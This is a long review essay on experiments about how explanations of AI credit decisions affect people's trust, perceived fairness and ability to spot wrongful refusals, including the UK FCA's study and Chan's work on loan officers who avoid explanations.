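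The experiment could not show whether people were right to trust the system more, because every group read about the same model. Schoeffer and colleagues write that, for an untrustworthy system, more explanation should ideally make people feel better informed and trust it less. They left testing this to later work, and the UK financial regulator has since run an experiment on whether people can spot wrong credit decisions.

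### A loan game with fifteen players

Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found a much larger gain in trust, but from very little data. Players of an online game looked at loan applications and received a recommendation from an AI system, which put them in the position of a loan officer rather than an applicant. Because a loan officer can overrule the system, trust here means a willingness to take its advice, whereas an applicant's trust concerns a decision that someone else has already made.

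Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.51 with feature importance, 3.87 with added context and 4.22 with an interactive explanation that players could question. There were only 15 players, and each saw one kind of explanation, so an even split would leave three or four people per group. With four people each in the no-explanation and interactive groups, the 1.24-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 1.2, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to about 2.4 points.

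The paper reports that trust differed significantly between the four groups. Assuming one score per player and groups of nearly equal size, its published averages and spreads give an F value of about 2.6, below the roughly 3.6 needed for significance. But each player used two AI systems, and the reported result may come from treating one player's two ratings as if they came from different people. That would double the sample to 30 and give an F value of about 5. Sunny also states that 15 people were enough to detect medium-sized effects. For a comparison of four separate groups at the paper's own threshold, the usual calculation gives about 250 people.

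One AI system in the study was right about 90% of the time and the other about 65%. A good explanation should raise trust in the accurate system and lower it in the inaccurate one. The paper gives no separate averages for the two, but Sunny reports that players accepted the inaccurate system more readily when they could follow or challenge its reasoning. If a larger study found the same, that would be a reason to worry about interactive explanations.

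In a companion interview study, *Trust in Transparency* (Sunny, 2025), participants did take the applicant's role. Sunny had seven friends and neighbours each submit ten invented loan applications to an AI system and asked what they thought of its explanations. One worked out a rough counterfactual by trial and error, finding that the system approved an income of 30,000 but refused 25,000. Another asked whether they could ask the system questions. These responses are a reason to test interactive explanations properly, but seven interviews cannot show how much such explanations affect trust.

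### Reasons compared with advice

A refused applicant may care more about how to get the loan next time than about how the model works. In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera tested this in 2024 with 138 people, just over half of whom had applied for a bank loan before. The participants imagined that they wanted to buy a house and that AI systems at five banks had refused them. They then read a letter from each bank, in random order.

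One letter gave no explanation. Two gave a reason, insufficient income or an insufficient bank balance. The other two gave advice, saying that the applicant would have a better chance with a 10% higher income or a 10% smaller loan. After each letter, participants rated the bank and its decision from 1 to 5. The averages below follow from the published regression results.

| | No explanation | Reason | Advice |
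|---|---|---|---|
| Informational fairness | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Fairness of the decision | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Fairness of the procedure | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |
| Appeal of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |

A short explanation, "Due to insufficient monthly income", raised the ratings greatly, even though it contained no weights or threshold. Advice raised them by a further 0.3 to 0.4 points on most measures, but by only 0.1 for the fairness of the procedure. The 0.1-point difference was no longer significant when Langer and Valera accounted for whether people had applied for a loan before.

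An error makes the comparison between reasons and advice harder to interpret. One of the letters with a reason should have mentioned the size of the loan but mentioned the bank balance instead, so the reasons were about income and savings, while the advice was about income and the size of the loan. Langer and Valera also point out that advice reveals more about how the system works. People may have liked the advice because they understood the decision better, not because it gave them something to do.

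The type of advice mattered too. Participants found advice to request a smaller loan 0.39 points easier to act on than advice to increase their income, but they found the bank that suggested the smaller loan 0.20 points less appealing. Langer and Valera think this makes sense in hindsight, since people ask for a certain amount for a reason. A smaller loan, though easier to request, may not cover what the applicant needs the money for.

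Seeing five letters in a row probably enlarged the differences, because a letter without a reason looks worse next to four that contain one. The gap in informational fairness between no explanation and advice was 1.63 points. In the experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues, where each person saw only one kind of explanation, the gap between the extreme groups was 0.97. This comparison is rough because the two questionnaires were not identical.

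Langer and Valera measured the appeal of a bank, including whether people would recommend it to others, rather than trust. Appeal is related to trust but is closer to customer satisfaction. They also warn that advice can backfire. A borrower who follows advice to raise their income by 10% and is then refused again may be angrier than one who got no advice.

### A right of appeal and a human check

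Advice helps with the next application, while an appeal may change the present decision. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, varied both the explanation and the chance to appeal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had refused. Four things varied at random, which made 24 versions of the story:

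- Kim received no explanation, or one that gave the weight of each fact and some counterfactuals.
- The system decided alone, or a bank employee checked the cases in which it was unsure.
- Kim had no right of appeal, could object and send more information to the same decision-maker, or could ask a new person to decide.
- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

All participants saw which facts the bank had asked for, so the group without an explanation resembled the earlier study's group that read only the list of facts. The explanation raised informational fairness by roughly one standard deviation. This confirms the earlier result with different materials, and the researchers had registered their predictions before collecting the data.

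Participants rated procedural fairness, the fairness of the process itself, higher when Kim had a right of appeal. Whether the appeal went to the same decision-maker or to a new person made no significant difference. The researchers measured procedural fairness with seven questions, about matters such as consistency, bias and whether Kim could correct a mistake. The appeal had by far its largest effect on the question about correcting mistakes. It had a smaller effect on how much say participants thought Kim had, and even with an appeal they tended to think Kim had little. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice in the process at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to send more information and −0.65 with a new human decision.

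The human check had no detectable effect on procedural fairness. The data were about seven times as likely if the check had no effect as if it had one. In a less strict, unplanned analysis, the check slightly lowered ratings of consistency and freedom from bias. In written comments, many participants still asked for more human involvement. They may have seen little value in an employee who steps in only when the system is unsure, so a human decision in every case might still matter.

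Lawyers often defend explanations by saying that people need them to contest a decision. If participants had thought this way, a right of appeal should have increased perceived fairness more when it came with an explanation. Yurrita and colleagues found no such interaction, and their data favoured its absence by about thirteen to one. But participants only imagined that Kim could appeal, and someone who had to write an appeal would soon notice if they didn't know the reasons for the decision.

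The explanation worked about equally well for the house and the holiday, although participants agreed that more was at stake with the house. Within lending, at least, Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that explanations matter less when the stakes are lower. This is relevant to comparing loans with parking fines, because a fine usually matters less to a person than a mortgage.

In another unplanned analysis, the explanation helped people with little self-rated knowledge of AI more than it helped others. But in written comments, 51 of the 134 people who read an explanation wanted to know more about the process or the system, and 23 warned that more information could make the decision harder to understand.

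### Counterfactuals after approvals and refusals

Yurrita and colleagues chose their explanation after a pilot study in which 58 people compared five kinds. The most popular, with 43% of the choices, combined counterfactuals with the weight of each fact. Counterfactuals alone got only 16%, although researchers in the field often recommend them.

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, found that the type of explanation people prefer depends on whether the loan is approved. In their larger study, 960 people read about a fictional applicant who had asked a bank for a loan to buy a laptop or a house and had been approved or refused. They repeatedly chose whether the applicant would prefer a counterfactual explanation or one that ranked the facts by importance.

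The published estimates let readers calculate how often a person with average preferences would choose a ranking of the facts for and against the applicant over a counterfactual of equal length and detail.

| | Laptop loan | Mortgage |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approved the loan | 86% | 83% |
| Bank refused the loan | 57% | 49% |

After an approval, people clearly preferred the ranking to the counterfactual. After a refusal, the two formats were about equally popular, with no significant differences between them. This fits common sense, because refused applicants can use a counterfactual to see how to get the loan, while approved applicants only see how they could lose it.

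Ramon and colleagues also compared lending with online advertising in a study of 216 people. Participants preferred a ranking to a counterfactual as an explanation for advertisements and approved loans, but showed no clear preference when a loan was refused. The difference between advertisements and refused loans may therefore be due to the refusal rather than the domain. It is also hard to separate the effect of the domain from that of an unfavourable outcome when comparing lending with fines.

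Another result is more likely to reflect a real difference between domains. For loans, people preferred explanations that named specific facts, while for advertisements they preferred general categories, such as "sports websites" instead of the name of one site. They preferred specific facts whether the loan was approved or refused, and whether it was for a laptop or a house. However, the researchers did not measure whether the preferred explanations led to more trust.

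*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested another format, the semi-factual, which describes a change that would have made no difference. Participants chose which of two pieces of feedback from a bank was more useful. In one example, the shorter version said that the bank would have refused the applicant even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer version added that this was because she was 57. According to the study's full title, people prefer the more elaborate version. As in Górski's example, the added reason does not help the applicant get a loan but could be evidence of age discrimination.

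### How far the loan experiments agree

The experiments differ in what participants had to do and in whether the researchers measured trust at all.

| Study | Participants | Their role | Measure closest to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoeffer and colleagues | 397 | Judged a stranger's refusal | Perceived trustworthiness |
| Sunny's loan game | 15 | Acted as loan officers | Trust in the tool |
| Langer and Valera | 138 | Imagined their own refusal | Appeal of the bank |
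| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 | Judged a stranger's refusal | Overall fairness |
| Ramon and colleagues | 216 and 960 | Chose for a fictional person | None |

Three experiments with different texts and designs found that an explained refusal scores higher on informational fairness than an unexplained one. This is the best-supported finding, but also the least surprising, because informational fairness is the measure most closely tied to the explanation itself. The evidence that explanations make lenders seem more trustworthy comes almost entirely from the half-point gain in one study of 397 participants. Sunny's game study is too small to add much support.

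No participant in these five studies had a real loan at stake. Langer and Valera suspect that advice would matter more to people a bank has actually refused. It could also matter less to them, because someone who has just lost a house may be unwilling to believe the bank's reasons.

*Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024) came a little closer to real stakes. Across three experiments, 1,497 participants played small-business owners with 600 coins. They paid 50 coins for each loan application and received 100 if the bank's AI model approved it, and they could spend another 5 trying to improve their credit score. The bank never explained its decisions, but participants could see how often it approved applicants from their own group and from another. Some faced a model biased against their group.

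These participants rated the biased model as less fair, but they were no less willing to keep applying or to work on their credit score. One likely reason is that applying is worthwhile whenever the chance of approval is above 50%, whether or not the model is fair. A borrower who needs money may reason the same way. If so, an explanation could make a bank seem fairer or more trustworthy without changing what its customers do.

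## The UK financial regulator's experiment on judging credit decisions

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could tell when a credit decision was wrong. They showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on credit card applications, three of which were wrong, and paid participants for each one they judged correctly. People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more likely to feel they had enough information, but they were worse at noticing when its reasoning was flawed.

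The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, published the study as a research note. Four of the six authors worked there, but the note presents the authors' views, not the regulator's. The FCA has no specific rule about explaining AI, but its Consumer Duty requires firms to give customers the information they need to make good decisions and, where appropriate, to test whether their messages work.

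### Five applications, three of them wrongly refused

The researchers trained a simple model on credit records to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. The model was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in acceptance or refusal. The researchers then used it to construct five cases.

| Applicant | Decision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No debt collection accounts or late payments, income of £40,000 | Accepted | None |
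| Four debt collection accounts, 96% of credit limit in use, income of £21,117 | Refused | None |
| No debt collection accounts or late payments, income of £40,000 | Refused | The lender's data wrongly included a debt collection account |
| One debt collection account, no late payments, 11% of credit limit in use, income of £180,000 | Refused | The algorithm looked only at the debt collection account |
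| No debt collection accounts, one late payment, 80% of credit limit in use, income of £280,000 | Refused | The algorithm ignored the income |

Participants imagined being each applicant in turn. They read a profile, which the researchers told them to treat as true, and then a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors. According to the messages, the algorithm only helped credit card officers find risky applications.

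Participants earned money for correct judgments, which gave them a reason to read carefully. But none of them was applying for a card, so their incentives differed from those of a real applicant, who wants the card. A real applicant might challenge a correct refusal because it is easy to try, or ignore a wrong one and apply to another bank.

### Four kinds of explanation

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The applicant with an income of £180,000 shows how they differed.

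| Explanation | What the message contained |
|---|---|
| Data-centric | All six facts available to the algorithm, each with its source and the average for past applicants |
| Feature-importance | Only the fact the algorithm used, the debt collection account, with its importance ("most important") and its effect (it made approval less likely) |
| Combined | The same single fact with its importance and effect, and also its source and the average for past applicants |
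| Combined with the rule | The same as the combined explanation, plus the rule that the algorithm rejects anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts in the past 24 months, which means one or more |

The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) contains the full messages, which differ in two further ways. The data-centric message put the applicant's income of £180,000 next to the average of £43,166, while the other three left income out, though everyone could still see the applicant's income in the profile. It was also the only message that included a warning that the algorithm does not always use all the facts listed.

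No group received a refusal without an explanation, because Belton and colleagues thought that asking people whether a decision was accurate would not be very informative without telling them anything about how the lender had made it. The researchers used the data-centric explanation as the baseline because it was the only one that did not describe how the algorithm treated each fact.

Their reason is convincing for the case with wrong data, since nobody could have spotted the error without seeing the data. It is less convincing for the two applicants with high incomes, because participants could have judged those refusals from the profile alone. A group that did so would have shown whether the data-centric explanation helped or merely did less harm than the others. The experiment only compares explanations with each other, so it cannot show that any of them is worse than no explanation.

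### How well people judged the decisions

The first column of figures gives the percentage of the data-centric group who judged correctly or agreed with a statement. The other columns give the difference from that group in percentage points, adjusted for age and sex.

| | Data-centric | Feature-importance | Combined | Combined with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
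| Correct acceptance | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Confident to disagree | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

All differences of two points or more are statistically significant. Some of the adjusted standard errors in the annex appear to be printed beside the wrong rows, but the unadjusted percentages support the same conclusions.

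The type of explanation made no significant difference to how people judged the two correct decisions. It mattered most when the algorithm had used accurate information badly. About half of those who read the data-centric explanation challenged the refusal of the applicant who earned £280,000, compared with fewer than a third of those who read the combined explanation with the rule.

When the lender had the wrong data, the feature-importance and combined explanations helped slightly. The benefit looks larger when we also consider whether people identified the error. Participants who challenged a decision chose a reason from a list, and according to the messages, the lender would reconsider only if the reason was valid. Multiplying the share who challenged by the share of challengers who chose the right reason shows that about 64% of the data-centric group did both, compared with 73% to 76%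 of the other groups. For the refusal that ignored income, the same calculation gives 31% for the data-centric group and about 15% for the others.

For the applicant with £180,000, few people chose the intended reason, that the algorithm relied too much on one fact. Most chose another option, that it had ignored important information. The two complaints are nearly the same, so this result probably reflects the list of options more than confusion about the decision.

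All five cases were about credit cards, so the experiment cannot compare lending with another domain. It shows that, even within one domain, the effect of an explanation can change direction from one error to another. A researcher who compared a loan refused because of wrong data with a fine issued under a bad rule could therefore mistake an effect of the error for an effect of the domain.

### What happened when people saw the rule

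The two combined explanations differed only in whether they included the rule, so comparing them best shows its effect. Without the rule, 71% of participants challenged the refusal based on a single fact; with it, 59% did. The share who challenged the refusal that ignored income fell from 36% to 31%. Each of these drops has a margin of error of about 3 points. For the refusal based on wrong data, the share fell from 95% to 93%. If a lender wrongly refused 100 people because of a single fact, as it did the applicant with £180,000, showing them the rule would lead about 12 fewer to challenge the mistake.

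That applicant's case suggests how this could happen. The applicant has one debt collection account, which is above the rule's threshold of 0.5, so the algorithm followed its rule and every statement in the message is true. An applicant who checks only this will find nothing wrong. But the refusal is sensible only if one debt collection account should outweigh an income four times the average, a record without late payments and little use of existing credit, and checking that the algorithm followed its rule doesn't show whether it should.

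The same check also fails when the data are wrong. The message lists one debt collection account, which is again more than 0.5, so the applicant can find the error only by comparing the message with their own profile. Most people did this whether or not they saw the rule, presumably because a false statement about yourself is easier to notice than a true one that should have counted for less.

The rule may have made people more willing to accept any refusal, rather than worse at telling correct refusals from incorrect ones. The one correct refusal in the experiment doesn't show which, because that applicant had four debt collection accounts and nearly everyone accepted the decision whatever they read. The researchers would have needed a correct refusal that looked unfair, such as one given to a high earner with one debt collection account who later missed payments. If the rule made people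 accept that refusal more often too, it would also spare lenders some groundless complaints.

Belton and colleagues also asked three questions about how the algorithm worked, and the explanations did not consistently improve understanding. People in the other three groups were 16 to 18 points better than the data-centric group at identifying the most important fact, which was expected because the data-centric message didn't rank the facts. On the algorithm's basic role, 46% of the data-centric group answered correctly, and the figure was 12 points lower with the rule. The correct answer was that the algorithm compares the applicant with similar people and flags risky cases for manual review. A rule with a fixed threshold makes no such comparison, so some people who answered incorrectly may have assumed that the rule fully described how the algorithm worked.

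### Two hypotheses about the cause

Belton and colleagues propose two hypotheses, which they did not design the experiment to test. The first, that errors are harder to spot when there is more information to review, could explain the results for wrong data. In the wrong-data case, only one figure was false, and the table in the data-centric message had 18 entries, compared with three in the feature-importance message and five in the combined one.

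The hypothesis does not explain why people missed flawed reasoning. The tables for the applicant with £180,000 had the same numbers of entries, yet people who read the shortest message did worse than those who read the longest. In this case, what the information was about seems to have mattered more than how much there was, so "more information can hurt" is a poor summary of the experiment, although the authors draw a similar conclusion.

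The second hypothesis is that information about the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the algorithm followed that logic rather than whether the logic is sound. The effect of the rule fits this hypothesis well. The extra text is unlikely to be the main cause, because the rule for the applicant with £180,000 had only one condition but led to a 12-point drop, while the rule for the applicant with £280,000 had four conditions and led to a drop of only 5 points.

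The lower scores of the feature-importance and combined groups are weaker evidence for this hypothesis, because the messages those groups read left out the applicant's income and the warning about unused facts. Either omission could have made people less likely to wonder whether the algorithm had ignored something, even if they never thought about its logic.

Earlier experiments suggest that how a message directs attention can matter a great deal. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's prediction was far too high. In the first two experiments, people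 who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

In the fourth experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and again the formula did no detectable harm. The data-centric message may have worked a little like the warning about unusual rooms, since it put an income of £180,000 next to an average of £43,166. A lender could test this by adding the income and the average to the message with the rule.

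### Confidence and accuracy

After the five decisions, 62% of the data-centric group felt they had received enough information, and the share was 12 to 16 points higher in the other groups. This question is close to informational fairness, the measure that explanations raised most consistently in the other loan experiments. The share was highest in the group shown the rule, which also missed the most mistakes. A lender that chose an explanation by asking customers whether they had enough information would therefore pick the one that was worst of the four for spotting wrong refusals.

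Confidence was also 4 to 6 points higher in the groups that learned about the algorithm's logic. The question asked how confident people would feel to disagree with a decision "if you thought it was wrong". Belton and colleagues describe the result as a gap between how well people thought they could judge the decisions and how well they did. But someone could truthfully say they would speak up about a mistake and still fail to notice one, so the result is better evidence that people felt ready to object than that they overestimated their ability to find errors.

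The researchers also asked about confidence only once, at the end, and published averages for each group. These averages don't show whether the people who became more confident were the ones who missed the errors. Testing that would require comparing each person's confidence with their own score, ideally with a separate confidence rating for each decision.

The experiment had no trust scale, so it cannot show whether the rule made people trust the lender or the algorithm more, as fuller explanations did in the study by Schoeffer and colleagues. The closest measure was a question about why people accepted a decision. They could answer that they trusted it, or that they agreed with it despite not trusting the algorithm. But the FCA's annex reports only the reasons people gave for challenging decisions. Figures on why people accepted decisions would help to show whether they missed the errors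 because they trusted the algorithm or because they saw nothing to object to.

### When accepting a refusal is misplaced reliance

Participants who accepted one of the three wrong refusals misplaced their reliance on the algorithm, whatever they felt about it. In the scenario, they also gave up a credit card they should have received. At most about 6% of the data-centric group made the opposite mistake of challenging the correct refusal.

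Misplaced reliance of this kind is harmful because the applicant may be the only person able to catch the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable overall, but the person affected by a decision has to find the error in their own case. A model can pass every overall test and still be wrong about one applicant. If that applicant reads the explanation and accepts the refusal, the lender may never learn of the mistake.

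The argument depends on the refusals being wrong, which is more certain for one of them than for the other two. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two ways a refusal can be incorrect. The applicant might have repaid, or the applicant's true details might have indicated a low enough risk for the lender to accept. Because the applicants in the experiment were invented, nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. The FCA researchers therefore called a decision wrong if it did not match their own prediction of missed payments, and they acknowledge that real lenders also consider other factors.

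The case with wrong data is hardly debatable, because the lender acted on a debt collection account that did not exist. The cases with high earners are more debatable. Freiesleben and colleagues note that many people think a very high salary is enough to justify credit, although large debts or an unstable job history can outweigh it. The applicant with £280,000 had made a late payment and was using 80% of a £2,000 limit. That debt is only £1,600, about two days' income before tax, so the refusal looks like a mistake. Still, someone might reasonably wonder why a person with that income had paid late. Some people who accepted this refusal may have disagreed with the researchers' judgement rather than relied too much on the algorithm.

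Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations give applicants weak grounds for overturning a decision, even when the explanation conflicts with common sense. Such a conflict can show that the model makes errors about similar people, but the decision about this applicant may still be right. They think applicants would have a stronger case if they could point to incorrect data or important facts the model left out. The wrong refusals in the FCA's experiment contain errors much like these.

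One of their proposals is to let applicants change the inputs and see what the model would decide. Huang and Grote suggest something similar, with a limit on the number of tries. The applicant with £180,000 could enter an income of £500,000, see another refusal and realise that income had made no difference. None of the four messages in the FCA experiment allowed this. Applicants would still have to think of testing their income, and they are more likely to do so if the lender's message mentions it.

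## Whether people seek explanations of lending decisions

In most of the loan experiments, people received an explanation whether they wanted one or not. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to act as loan officers and let them choose whether to see an AI system's predictions about borrowers and the reasons for those predictions. Most people wanted the predictions, but fewer than half wanted the reasons.

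### A choice between two borrowers

The main experiment had 2,512 participants, according to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren’t Questioning AI Advice Enough*, an article about the research. They reviewed pairs of requests for $10,000 from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. The profiles included each borrower's income, race, gender and family size. In each pair, the AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer borrower, or override it and approve both. (The summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, *Explanations on Mute*, describes a single loan for two borrowers, but the study's registration has two loans.)

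The experiment publicly registered as *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025) involved real borrowers and real money. A randomly selected response would determine what a private US lender did, and Chan planned to exclude anyone who failed to understand this. In this respect, the stakes were higher than in the other loan experiments, though they were higher for the borrowers than for the participants.

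Chan randomly assigned participants to receive either a fixed bonus or a bonus paid only if the loan was repaid, so the second group shared the lender's interest in repayment. The fixed bonus was $0.50 and the conditional one was $1.00, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a third-party summary of the paper.

Chan measured demand for an explanation by having participants choose, before the lending decision, whether to see one. A smaller group also chose whether to see the AI's prediction. Some participants read a hint that the AI might have used financial facts, some read that it might have used demographic ones, and some got no hint. In another version, the borrowers differed in whether their phone numbers were odd or even, rather than in race and gender. Participants who looked at the explanation saw a vague description of how a neural network predicts risk. Some also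 saw a SHAP breakdown of the high-risk borrower's score, which covered either finances alone or finances, race and gender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the prediction and about 45% chose to see the explanation, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. The repayment bonus made people more likely to want the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation, according to Altiorem. The increase in skipping was about 10 points when Chan drew attention to fairness, but it faded when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics.

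These figures also imply that roughly half of the people on fixed pay skipped the explanation, even though reading it could not reduce their pay. The conflict between pay and fairness therefore accounts for only a small part of the low demand. Other people may have skipped the explanation because they expected a dull technical text or thought a risk score was all they needed.

### Why people want a prediction but not its explanation

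Suppose a participant on the repayment bonus approves one of the two borrowers. If the AI's risk scores are right, the participant earns the $1.00 about half the time by choosing at random and more than 90% of the time by choosing the safer borrower. The prediction is therefore worth at least 40 cents to this participant.

The explanation adds little to that, and it might reveal that the AI marked a borrower down for being a woman or not being White. The participant would then have to either follow a recommendation that seems unfair or risk the bonus by overriding it. A participant who never looks at the explanation can take the AI's advice and keep assuming it reflects the borrowers' finances. Chan calls this willful ignorance.

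The version with phone numbers is good evidence for this account. When the borrowers differed only in their phone numbers, the difference between the two pay groups almost vanished. If people on the repayment bonus were in more of a hurry, or had less use for explanations in general, they should have skipped them just as often in this version too.

People also had reason to expect an explanation to make the decision harder. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. Altiorem describes this as a 40.6% increase, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. The effect remained after Chan adjusted for how accurate people thought the AI was, so they were probably reacting to unfairness rather than doubting its predictions. Still, most people who learned of the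 bias did not switch to equal treatment.

Participants who avoided explanations still faced disapproval from others. Chan let participants pay a small amount to cut the bonus of someone else who had made a selfish decision. They cut the earnings of people on the repayment bonus who had accepted a biased recommendation by an average of 13.3%. The penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender played a part. A loan officer who doesn't read an explanation may feel less guilty, but a colleague or regulator who learns of that choice may judge it harshly.

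It is hard to say how far this applies to a real bank. A loan officer's salary or commission is worth far more than a dollar, which could strengthen the temptation to avoid explanations. But a bank can require its staff to read them, and can record whether they do.

### What people would pay for an explanation

Chan's second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (Chan, 2025), examined how much people valued an explanation and why. Chan planned for 1,000 participants. They had to guess whether a past applicant had repaid a loan, and they earned a bonus if they were right. The AI had labelled the applicant high risk, and participants could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main fact behind the label.

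Chan used a standard method to get honest bids. A participant names the highest price they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys the explanation at the drawn price. Bidding too low risks missing a good deal, and bidding too high risks overpaying, so participants do best by bidding what the explanation is worth to them.

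Each participant bid twice. Before the second bid, they read a private note saying the applicant's two-year employment gap was for an accredited training programme. The AI had learned from data in which such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job. The note therefore made the explanation more useful, as the best guesses show.

| Main fact behind the label | Best guess without the note | Best guess with the note |
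|---|---|---|
| The employment gap | Defaulted | Repaid |
| Something else | Defaulted | Defaulted |

The explanation could change a sensible participant's guess only if they had the note, so the note should have raised bids. Bids instead fell by 25.6%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. People may have thought they had already learned what they needed from the note. When Chan took participants through the reasoning in the table beforehand, bids rose by 23.7%.

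Everyone bid without the note first, so some of the fall in bids could come from people losing interest by the second round. But people who had the tutorial bid in the same order, and their bids went up. A more serious concern is that people may have picked up from the tutorial what answer Chan was looking for.

The experiment was also designed to separate curiosity from usefulness. Half of the participants were to see the explanation only after they could no longer change their guess, when it could not help them win the bonus, so any money they bid for it reflects curiosity. This is a stricter test than a questionnaire. Chan's abstract reports the effect of private information but not the size of these bids.

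### Loan officers and refused applicants

All of Chan's participants judged other people's loans, so the results do not show what a refused applicant wants. The main motive for avoiding an explanation was that evidence of bias is awkward for a loan officer whose bonus depends on following the AI. A refused applicant would often have reason to seek that evidence, because it gives them grounds for a complaint. But an applicant could have other reasons to avoid an explanation, such as not wanting to read a list of their own financial failings.

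The second experiment may be more relevant to applicants, because they nearly always have private information. A borrower knows why they were out of work, or that a debt on the bank's records belongs to someone else. An explanation is especially valuable to someone who can check it against such knowledge. If borrowers make the same mistake as Chan's participants, some will ignore an explanation because they already know their own circumstances, and will never discover that the bank got those circumstances wrong.

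The loan experiments offer only indirect evidence on whether people seek explanations. In the study by Schoeffer and colleagues, most people who read an unexplained refusal felt they had too little information, but they were judging a stranger's loan and did not have to ask a bank for anything.

### Whether an explanation satisfies curiosity

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025) tested *MetaExplainer*, software that answers questions about an AI system's diabetes predictions. They recruited 20 students and researchers who worked with AI. After reading explanations, 93% of respondents gave a neutral or positive answer to the statement "I want to know more about what the AI did," and 87% did so when asked about wanting to know what the AI would have done if something had been different.

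Chari and colleagues concluded that the software had satisfied people's curiosity, but agreeing that one wants to know more suggests the opposite. The result is weak evidence either way, because the 93% includes neutral answers and nobody rated their curiosity before reading an explanation, so we can't tell whether it changed. The percentages also match 15 respondents rather than 20 (14 out of 15 is 93%). Chari and colleagues also report that the software helped people build trust, yet only a third gave a neutral or positive answer about having confidence in it.

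The statements resemble those in XAITK's *Curiosity Checklist*, a tool for finding out what people want to know so that a system can tailor its explanations. Ticking more boxes is meant to indicate deeper curiosity. A high score is useful for deciding what to explain next, but it does not measure how well the last explanation worked.

Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, measured curiosity before and after an explanation. In one of their studies, 396 US adults each rated their curiosity about a textbook question, such as why the angle of the sun affects the seasons, then read the answer and rated their curiosity again. Curiosity fell by about half a standard deviation, a moderate drop. The study had no group without an answer, so some of the drop could come from rating the same question twice.

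Explanations may also make people curious about related questions. Participants who found the answer more satisfying were more curious about such questions. Part of this link probably reflects personality, because these participants were also more curious about unrelated questions. That link was only about half as strong (0.17 against 0.32 standard deviations for each standard deviation of satisfaction). Interest in the topic could explain some of the difference, since someone who loves astronomy may enjoy an answer about the sun and want to read more about it anyway. Liquin and Lombrozo's *Inquiry, Theory-Formation, and the Phenomenology of Explanation*, an earlier study of 171 adults, found that the link with related questions remained after adjusting for interest and knowledge. But it did not vary how satisfying the answers were, so neither study shows that a better explanation causes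 more curiosity.

The comments that Schoeffer and colleagues collected fit the same pattern, although a refused loan is very different from a science question. Counterfactuals explained why the system had refused the loan, but raised a new question about the counterfactuals themselves. Asking only whether people "want to know more" would miss this change, so it would be better to ask separately about the original decision and about the questions that the explanation raises.

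People may become less curious after reading an answer without having understood it. In the study of 396 adults, Liquin and Lombrozo found no link between satisfaction and scores on a short test of what the answer said. In a later study, though, people who were more satisfied remembered the explanation slightly better. Fewer questions from customers therefore may not mean that a bank's letters are clear.

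### What a request for an explanation reveals

People who are more curious sometimes ask for answers later or less often. *Curiosity and the desire for agency* reports an experiment in which 24 students waited longer before requesting the answer to a trivia question when they were more curious about it. They may have wanted to work it out for themselves, which a borrower can rarely do with a bank's model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied people who judged job applicants and could ask an AI for help. Those who scored higher on a scale of curiosity and exploration asked less often. People who did ask were less confident, so a request may reflect doubt more than curiosity.

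In a survey for *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), people were also more likely to want an explanation of a household robot's action the more it surprised them. If the same holds for automated decisions, a borrower who expected approval should want the reasons more than one who expected a refusal. A driver fined for parking in a bay they knew was for permit holders may want little explanation.

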